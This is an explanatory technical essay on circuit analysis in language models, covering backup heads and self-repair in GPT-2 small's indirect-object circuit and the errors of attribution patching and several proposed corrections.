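The researchers also tested whether the circuit was complete. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and needs only one, a circuit with just one of them reproduces the behaviour but leaves out half the explanation. To check for such gaps, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the remaining logit differences. These were close when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, adding one head at a time to the removed set, the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact logit difference. These worst-case sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain them.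 So even with eight backup heads, the circuit misses some of what the model can do when heads are removed.

Faithfulness, the usual test, would not have revealed this. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1. It scored better on faithfulness but was much easier to prove incomplete, because removing random sets of heads or whole groups was enough to make it differ from the full model.

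The same paper briefly reports a joint effect among MLP layers. The model still performed well after ablating any single MLP layer except the first, but ablating all the layers after the first together made it unable to do the task. The researchers left the MLPs' role for future work.

### Joint and summed damage

Four years later, Gong and colleagues ablated the same heads by setting their outputs to zero. On their prompts, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

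| Ablated heads | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads does almost twice the damage that the single ablations predict. Random sets of the same size were roughly additive, so removing many heads doesn't by itself explain the excess. It comes from the interaction between the name movers and the backups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Within each group, ablating the heads together does slightly less damage than the sum of the single ablations, so a researcher who tested combinations of name movers but left the backups in place would have seen no sign of redundancy.

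Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group writes directly towards the correct name, before and after they ablated the name movers.

| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, so the documented backups supply slightly less than half of the heads' compensation. The other heads include the two negative name movers, so some of the compensation may come from heads that stop reducing the logit difference. This could also help explain why ablating all eleven heads still leaves about half of the logit difference.

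Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters by ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The response is also gradual. When they scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the damage from ablating a backup grew at every step, while the damage from ablating randomly chosen heads did not.

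### Which backups respond?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured individual heads by a different method, replacing each head's output with its value on a prompt about three other people, so the losses are not directly comparable with those of Gong and colleagues. The name mover L9H9 has the largest pure effect, but its interaction cancels most of that effect under noising. For L9H6, the interaction (−1.558) outweighs the pure effect (+1.085), so ablating the head improves the logit difference by 0.473. L9H6 therefore ranks 142nd out of 144 heads by noising, among heads that work against the answer, although it is one of the three main heads that write the answer.

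Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, tested whether later heads cause this misranking by responding to the ablation. With ordinary noising, the backups scored 0.74 as a group and the name movers only 0.14. The researchers then held later components at their values from the intact run, so they could not react to the ablation, and averaged over different choices of which components to hold. The name movers' score rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60, which restored the order their roles suggest.

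The eight backups behave differently from one another. The next table shows the loss in logit difference from ablating each one, first with the three name movers in place and then with all three ablated, calculated from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures. A negative loss means that ablating the head increases the logit difference.

| Backup | Loss, name movers present | Loss, name movers ablated | Change |
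|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |
| L10H2 | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| L10H6 | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| L11H9 | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| L10H1 | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H10 | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |

A backup head should matter more once the name movers are ablated. L10H2 clearly does, and L10H6 and L11H9 do to a lesser degree. But the importance of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 barely changes, although all three behave like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report this without explaining it.

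One reason may be how Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads. They ablated the name movers and then picked heads whose direct effect exceeded a cutoff, which a head can pass without having changed at all. L10H10 and L10H1 may be minor name movers that were contributing all along. L9H0's output can't change when the name movers are ablated, because L9H9 and L9H6 run in parallel with it in the same layer and L10H0 comes later. The same applies to L9H7, whose direct effect also changes little. Heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond, and the two largest changes occur there.

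L11H2 is the strangest of the eight heads. Ablating it helps the intact model, where it mostly copies "John", but hurts once the name movers are gone. Its interaction with the rest of the model, measured by noising and denoising, is +0.002, and its interaction with L9H9 alone is +0.008. From these two numbers, no one would expect the change of 0.596 that appears when all three name movers are missing. The published figures don't show whether this change comes from one of the other two name movers or from the combination, and nobody has identified the mechanism.

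L10H10 shows the opposite mismatch. It has a sizeable interaction with the rest of the model (−0.368) but almost none with the name movers, so it must interact with other components.

### Removing the circuit hurts more than removing every head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads reduced the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The larger ablation reduced it less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

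The other 118 heads must therefore lower the logit difference once the circuit is ablated. Ablating these heads reduces the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is working, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because the heads then push towards the wrong name. The interaction between the circuit and these heads is −2.52, which is larger in magnitude than the heads' own effect. Again, the paper doesn't identify a mechanism.

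This complicates two common measures of a circuit. Necessity is how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated, and here that is 129% of what disappears when every head is ablated. Faithfulness depends on the 1.44 figure, which describes the heads outside the circuit only while the circuit is working.

Interactions inside the circuit are also larger than the total suggests. The 26 separate losses add up to 5.66, only 0.91 more than the joint loss, because much larger interactions of opposite sign partly cancel. Every S-inhibition head has a negative cross-interaction with every duplicate token, induction and previous token head, as expected if it depends on their signal. These 36 terms add up to −3.49. The eight terms between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers are all positive and add up to +2.62, because the negative name movers do less harm without the S-inhibition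 heads.

### Partial overlap in the Greater-Than circuit

MLP1 and MLP2 are less redundant on the Greater-Than task than the name movers and backups are in their circuit. The loss from ablating both MLPs together is 1.24 times the sum of the losses from ablating each alone, compared with 1.9 times for the name movers and backups.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked whether this depends on how they ablate a layer. They first replaced each layer's output with its average over prompts whose starting year ends in 01, and then with its value on one matching prompt of that kind.

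| Pair | Cross-interaction, average | Cross-interaction, single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

All six signs agree, so MLP2's overlap with both of its neighbours doesn't depend on which of these two methods the researchers use.

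### How much of self-repair is takeover?

The backups are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They ablated entire attention layers on a dataset of factual statements. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect by ablating single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama.

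Self-repair is the difference between a head's direct effect and the drop in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated. The direct effect is what the head adds to that logit by writing to the final residual stream. If nothing else in the model responds to the ablation, the logit should fall by that amount. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

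Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the original effect, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction, as with L9H6 on the IOI task.

Part of self-repair needs no component to take over. Before computing logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. A useful head usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If the head is in the last layer and no other component responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

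$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. More than a third of the expected loss has disappeared, although no other component has changed its output.

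Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They are right to call the number directional, because elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The result also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and in every case when they set the output to zero.

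Another part comes from reduced opposition. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the first also removes that response, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though the direct effect was 1. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons that responded varied from prompt to prompt.

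On the IOI task, rescaling at the final LayerNorm can explain very little of the repair. In measurements by Gong and colleagues, the name movers directly supply 2.52 of the 2.57 logit difference. If no other component reacted, ablating them would leave about 0.05, and a slightly smaller divisor would hardly change that. The logit difference after ablation is actually 2.29, so other components must have changed their outputs. Rescaling at earlier layers could still trigger some of those changes. Gong and colleagues tested this by fixing the divisor at every layer to its value in the intact run. The backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, measured across the model's whole output. Most of their response is therefore active takeover, though reduced opposition from other heads may contribute to the overall repair.

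The name "backup" is still slightly misleading because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, backup name movers also move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. They also start moving names on IOI prompts if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one usually does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. On this view, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, self-repair is a by-product of building up a prediction layer by layer and doesn't require dedicated backup heads.

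The earlier steps of the circuit apparently lack the substitutes that the final step has. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. Gong and colleagues' figures also suggest this. Ablating the S-inhibition heads causes a drop of 1.31 and ablating the induction heads causes a drop of 1.34, each more than four times the drop from ablating the name movers.

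### What carries over to larger models?

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models with up to 7 billion parameters, so it isn't unique to GPT-2 small. They argue that it is often harmless for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than all the others, and underestimating one of them by a third won't push it out of the circuit. This argument assumes that repair is partial. They acknowledge that repair can be complete or excessive on a narrow task. On the IOI task, it moves one of the three main heads almost to the bottom of the ranking.

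There is much less evidence that larger models have similar groups of heads with backups. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that a small set of heads again wrote the answer, but some of them attended to neither name. Gong and colleagues note that backups have been documented only in the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so they tested eight models from other families on repeated sequences of random tokens, a task that relies on induction heads. In every model, ablating the four main induction heads and ten others chosen by their method did more damage than ablating the same four and ten random heads. This shows that further heads support the behaviour, but not that they were dormant beforehand, because heads that already matter on their own would also pass this test.

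*Slaying the Hydra* tested two larger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the IOI task and four others. Preventing later heads from reacting during the search for circuits made the resulting circuits worse on all three of the paper's measures in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it made them more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. If larger models had backups like those in GPT-2 small, one might have expected the search to improve everywhere. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads with several functions, but they didn't investigate this.

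Even in GPT-2 small, the circuit describes the model's behavior on only one kind of prompt. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the correct name a second time, the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the repeated correct name as well as the repeated wrong name, which the circuit analysis didn't cover.

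The IOI circuit shows that joint effects can be large in a trained language model, and that ranking heads by ablating them one at a time can be badly wrong, but not how common such effects are. Its heads also fall into groups with recognisable functions, so researchers knew which heads to ablate together. In a larger model without such groups, they would first have to find the right combinations.

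## When does attribution patching go wrong, and what do corrections repair?

GPT-2 small has few enough heads that researchers can ablate them in groups. In larger models, even patching every component once can take too much compute. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, with each neuron counted once per token position. Exact patching needs a separate run for each. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, proposed by Neel Nanda in 2022, which estimates all the effects from a single set of gradients. Several corrections remove much of the error in these estimates, but most aim only to match exact single-component patching, which still misses joint effects.

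### One gradient for every component

Write M(a) for the output metric as a function of one component's activation a. Patching moves the activation from a to a + δ, where δ is the difference between its values on the two prompts. By Taylor's theorem, the exact effect is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to this component's activation, and Φ contains the higher-order terms. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term, so it assumes the metric changes at its initial rate from a to a + δ.

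The researcher runs the model on both prompts to get δ for every component, then runs one backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients during training. This gives the gradient for every component at once, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components. Gradients from the clean run estimate the effects of noising, and gradients from the corrupted run estimate the effects of denoising.

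Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank components and then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly, which exposes any estimate that was too high. A component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero is never patched, so false negatives are the more serious problem.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to the connections between components, called edges, and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). In a small model that completes Python docstrings, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. The largest estimates were too high because the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off. On two of three tasks, EAP still recovered published circuits better than a slower method based on exact patching, so a ranking can be useful even if the individual estimates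 are poor.

Attribution patching can also fail completely with some metrics. KL divergence, a common one, measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the clean ones. It is zero in the clean run and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero for every component.

### Saturation

A sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and it is nearly flat far from zero. Suppose patching moves its input from 6 to 0. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the gradient at 6 predicts almost no change.

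| Estimate | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Gradient at 6 | −0.015 |
| One second-order step | −0.059 |
| Two second-order steps | −0.338 |
| Three second-order steps | −0.449 |
| Six second-order steps | −0.492 |
| Exact | −0.498 |

A second-order step adds the second-derivative term, but one step helps little because the second derivative at 6 is also tiny. Splitting the move into several steps works because each step uses the slope and curvature at a new point.

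Attention heads have the same problem. A head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others to give each position a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows a sigmoid curve, which is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. So when a head attends almost entirely to one token on the clean prompt, its gradient is near zero, even if the corrupted key would move its attention elsewhere.

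AtP\*, the method Kramár and colleagues propose, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about a city's country, queries and keys were among the worst false negatives, and this fix produced most of the improvement.

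Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two activations. In the sigmoid example, averaging the gradients at 5, 3 and 1 predicts a change of −0.497. The method converges on the exact effect as points are added, but each component needs its own series of runs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that ten points per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with 8 billion parameters.

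EAP-IG, a 2024 extension of EAP, avoids this extra computation by moving all components together from clean to corrupted and computing all their gradients at each point along the way, so it no longer measures the effect of changing one component alone. EAP-GP (2025) also aims to reduce saturation in circuit discovery, and Zhang and Wang list it among the methods that improve on plain attribution patching.

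### Cancellation between paths

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1, an error of only 11%, the estimated total is zero and the component drops out of the ranking.

AtP\* includes a correction called GradDrop for cases where direct and indirect effects cancel. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer breaks the cancellation if that layer carries part of the indirect effect. The method takes one backward pass per layer. In two of the worst cases that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. GradDrop helps less when researchers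 average over many prompts, because the cancellation usually depends on the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues also check how large any remaining false negatives could be. They patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't. The resulting estimates are unbiased if components don't interact but can be biased if they do, so this check is least reliable for components that matter only in combination.

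### Redistribution inside the softmax

The attention weights always sum to 1, so removing attention from one position moves it to others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show how this hides important scores. Let s be the attention weights, a the scores, z an output logit, and g_k the rate at which z changes with the weight on position k. Then

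$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If all the positions with substantial weights carry the same information, their g values are equal and the gradient is close to zero.

For example, suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Ablating either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other of those two positions, and the output stays at 1. Ablating both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0, so the two scores form an OR.

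The exact effect of ablating either score alone is also zero, so a better approximation of that effect would not help here, as it would with saturation. Even the mixed second derivative with respect to the two scores is close to zero in the clean run, because the interaction appears only when both scores change by a large amount.

Edin and colleagues therefore try to estimate the joint effect. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), recomputes the softmax during the backward pass at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal. Positions with different information then receive noticeable weight, so the differences in the formula no longer vanish.

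The authors found redistribution of this kind in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on cutoffs they chose. More convincingly, in the cases they flagged, ablating the two largest scores together consistently did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. They acknowledge that GIM assumes a change always reaches all the interacting scores at once, which can be wrong for a component that affects only one of them.

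### Rewriting the backward pass

GIM's remaining parts deal with normalisation and multiplication. GIM holds LayerNorm's normalisation factor fixed during the backward pass, so the estimate leaves out the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair.

Attribution patching can double count an effect when a component influences both factors of a product. Suppose a query is 4X, a key is 5X, and X is 3, so their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it adds the effect of changing the query with the key held fixed to the effect of changing the key with the query held fixed. GIM divides the gradient by 2 at such products. This correction is exact when both factors depend equally on the patched component, but inaccurate when the component mainly affects one of them.

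*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), a related method, keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back through a network. It holds both attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. For the activation functions inside MLP layers, it replaces the slope at the current point with the ratio of output to input, which is the average slope between zero and that point. A locally flat or steep stretch affects this ratio less than it affects the slope at a single point.

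On 100 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 Large, the correction raised the correlation between estimated and exact effects for MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. But because it holds attention weights fixed, the estimate leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. Edin and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method that also fixes attention weights, and it is why GIM changes the softmax gradient instead of removing it.

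### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀHδ. The matrix H would be far too large to store, but the calculation needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP). A first backward pass gives the gradient. Taking the dot product of the gradient and δ gives a single number, and differentiating that number in a second backward pass gives Hδ.

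The same term shows when the original estimate is unreliable. The reliability score is its size relative to the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta|}.$$

A score near 0 suggests that the straight-line estimate is good, and a score near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate. In the sigmoid example, the score of about 3 correctly indicates a problem but understates it, because the actual error is about 33 times the estimate.

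Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only components that score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. On the IOI task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is therefore better for choosing which estimates to recheck than for identifying which are wrong. A high threshold also loses much of the benefit. At 0.3, correcting the flagged components reduced the median error by only 10% in one test on Pythia-410M and 30% in one on Gemma-2-2B.

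If δ is large, the method divides it into K equal steps and recomputes both terms at the start of each:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta.$$

Doubling the number of steps doubles the cost and reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of four.

The next table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the factual task, the model completes statements of fact.

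| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | too costly |

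Five HVP steps nearly eliminate the error on the IOI task in GPT-2 and Llama, but barely reduce it on factual statements. Zhang and Wang compared five HVP steps with ten-point integrated gradients on nine tasks, using equal compute. The two methods were statistically tied on seven tasks, and HVP did better on the other two.

A single second-order step more than doubles the error in Pythia-410M. The sigmoid shows how this can happen. Moving its input from 2 to −4 lowers the output by 0.863. The gradient alone predicts a drop of 0.630, which is fairly close. Adding one second-order step predicts a drop of 2.069, which is impossible for a function that stays between 0 and 1. The curve bends sharply downwards at 2 but levels off as the input falls, and a single step applies the curvature at 2 to the whole move.

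Curvature probably doesn't explain all the remaining error in Pythia-410M. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but the error rises from 17.26% with 10 points to 18.47% with 35. The paper doesn't identify another cause.

Head L4H11 in GPT-2 small shows what a correction can do for a circuit. On the IOI task, its exact effect of 0.765 is the seventh largest of all 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174, which puts it in 27th place, just outside a circuit of 26 heads. One HVP step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score of 1.32 flags the head without any exact patching. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head, but Wang and colleagues list it as a previous token head.)

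### Where does the curvature come from?

According to Zhang and Wang, most of attribution patching's error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. They found that the second derivative of the output metric was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based on the activation function alone produced errors above 750%.

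The conclusion is secure for attention heads, because they patched each head's output, after its softmax. For neurons, however, their other results suggest that most of the error comes from the activation function itself. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same true effect as patching it just after, but in Pythia-410M the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it.

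The local correction may have failed for a simpler reason. If z is the neuron's input and f(z) its output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(f(z))\,f''(z) + M''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2.$$

The tested correction used f″, the curvature of the neuron's activation function, without multiplying it by M′, the neuron's influence on the output. A neuron with high curvature but no influence would therefore receive a large correction. Researchers can avoid much of the error by patching neurons after their activation functions, as Kramár and colleagues do.

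### Correcting from a few exact runs

The newest correction, Guided-AP, doesn't need second derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observe that attribution patching's errors for many components on one prompt have the same sign. Guided-AP patches a representative sample of components exactly, finds the median error, and adds it to the estimates for all unmeasured components. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

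In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead used the median error of the largest estimates, the result was worse than with no shift in eight of nine settings.

Errors also tend to recur for the same component on different prompts, so exact measurements on a few prompts can help correct estimates of its average effect on others. For factual statements, this correction reduced the error in the average estimates by 75% to 79% in two models. But on the IOI task, it raised the error by 52% in one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B. A learned correction therefore needs checking on each new task.

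### Curvature and cross terms are different errors

Adding up the separate effects can give the wrong joint effect even when each estimate is perfect. Let f = ab, and suppose patching changes both a and b from 1 to 0. The gradient estimate is −1 for each, which is correct because setting either factor to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0. The two estimates add up to −2, but patching both factors lowers f by only 1.

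The second-order expansion for two components shows what is missing:

$$\Delta f \approx \underbrace{g_a\delta_a + g_b\delta_b}_{-1\,-\,1} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}H_{aa}\delta_a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{bb}\delta_b^2}_{0\,+\,0} + \underbrace{H_{ab}\,\delta_a\delta_b}_{+1} = -1.$$

The terms with H_aa and H_bb describe curvature along a single component, and a per-component correction supplies them. Both are zero here because f is linear in each of a and b when the other is held fixed. The cross term, which contains H_ab, describes how changing one component changes the slope of f along the other. It is the local version of the exact interaction, which averages the same second derivative over the whole region between the clean and corrupted states.

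Whether an error counts as curvature along one component or a cross term between two depends on what we treat as a component. In the earlier example, the query and key both depend on X. If we patch X, the double counting of 180 is curvature along a single component, and the second-order correction removes it exactly. The same 180 is a cross term if we patch the query and key as two components, and correcting each of them separately doesn't account for it.

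Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their correction omits cross terms, and say that the number of HVPs needed to measure them all would grow with the square of the number of components. One HVP per component should be enough, because each gives the cross terms between that component and all the others. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that means 144 HVPs instead of 10,296, one for each pair. The results would still apply only near one state, so they would miss interactions such as the one between the two attention scores above.

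Some shortcuts mix the two kinds of term. Zhang and Wang describe a fast version that computes one HVP for all components together and then extracts each component's share. Taken literally, this would add ½ to the estimates for a and b, changing each from −1 to −½. EAP-IG gives the same values because it moves a and b together and averages their gradients along that path. The two estimates now sum to the correct effect of the joint change, but neither is the effect of changing one factor alone.

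Zhang and colleagues treat the cross terms as noise in one variant of their method. To estimate each component's own curvature, they multiply the shifts of all components by random signs and compute one HVP. The result for component i is

$$H_{ii} + \sum_{j\neq i} H_{ij}\,z_i z_j,$$

where each z is +1 or −1 at random and each H is measured in units of the components' shifts. Averaged over many draws, the sum disappears. For f = ab, each draw gives +1 or −1 and the average is 0, so the procedure removes the whole interaction. The authors are explicit that accurate estimates of separate effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

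Benchmark results support this distinction. In Zhang and Wang's tests on the five heads with the largest effects, GIM estimates single-component effects less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the IOI task in GPT-2, GIM's error is 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. (In a separate 20-prompt comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.) But GIM does better when researchers use the scores to choose whole circuits. The next table combines the two papers' results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which measures how much performance circuits of various sizes recover. Higher scores are better, and they can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that work against the answer.

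| Model and task | EAP-IG | Five HVP steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

GIM equals or beats the more accurate single-component method in all six cases. However, two teams ran the tests, and their scores for plain EAP differ noticeably on the science questions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the sign of each score, GIM only matches EAP-IG. Part of its advantage may therefore come from separating helpful components from harmful ones rather than from handling interactions.

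Researchers should be equally careful with reports that a correction recovers the right heads. Zhang and Wang report that one HVP step finds 100% of the top 26 heads for IOI, up from 96%, but they identify those heads by exact patching of one head at a time. A perfect estimate of noising would still rank the name mover L9H6 near the bottom, because exact noising ranks it there.

### What attribution graphs hold fixed

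Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, handle nonlinearities by holding them fixed. They rely on transcoders, small networks that approximate an MLP layer using a sparse set of features. Each graph covers one prompt and connects its tokens, the active features and the output logits, with edges that show how much one feature contributes to another.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, set out the calculation. The researcher keeps the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the on or off state of each feature at their values on the prompt. Everything between two features is then linear, and the contribution of feature s to feature t is

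$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)},$$

where a_s is the strength of feature s, the first vector is the direction it writes, J carries that direction through the frozen model, and the last vector is the direction that activates t. The input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

This exact sum doesn't mean the features act independently. Suppose a feature switches on when its input exceeds 1, and two earlier features supply 0.8 each. Removing either earlier feature switches the later one off, so the pair acts as an AND. If the threshold were 0.5, either earlier feature alone would keep the later one on. The graph shows the same two edges of 0.8 in both cases. Changing the features and rerunning the model can reveal the difference, but only for the combinations someone tests.

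Freezing attention hides a larger group of interactions. If a feature changes where a head attends, the graph has no edge for that effect. On the IOI task, the graph could show "Mary" being copied to the output but not the S-inhibition signal that steers the name movers away from "John". Freezing normalisation also hides how strengthening one feature weakens all the others.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, a software library for building these graphs. They name frozen attention as a limitation and plan to add attributions for attention, citing 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues as a step in that direction. Attention scores can be attributed to features because each score is the product of a query and a key. If the query and key are each a sum of feature contributions, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query's position and one from the key's, so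 the natural unit of explanation is a pair.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a model's weights. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple subcomponents and describe query-key matching as interactions between pairs of subcomponents. For example, one query subcomponent responds to certain forms of verbs such as "is". Together with one key subcomponent, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. A second key subcomponent plays mostly the same role with that query subcomponent.

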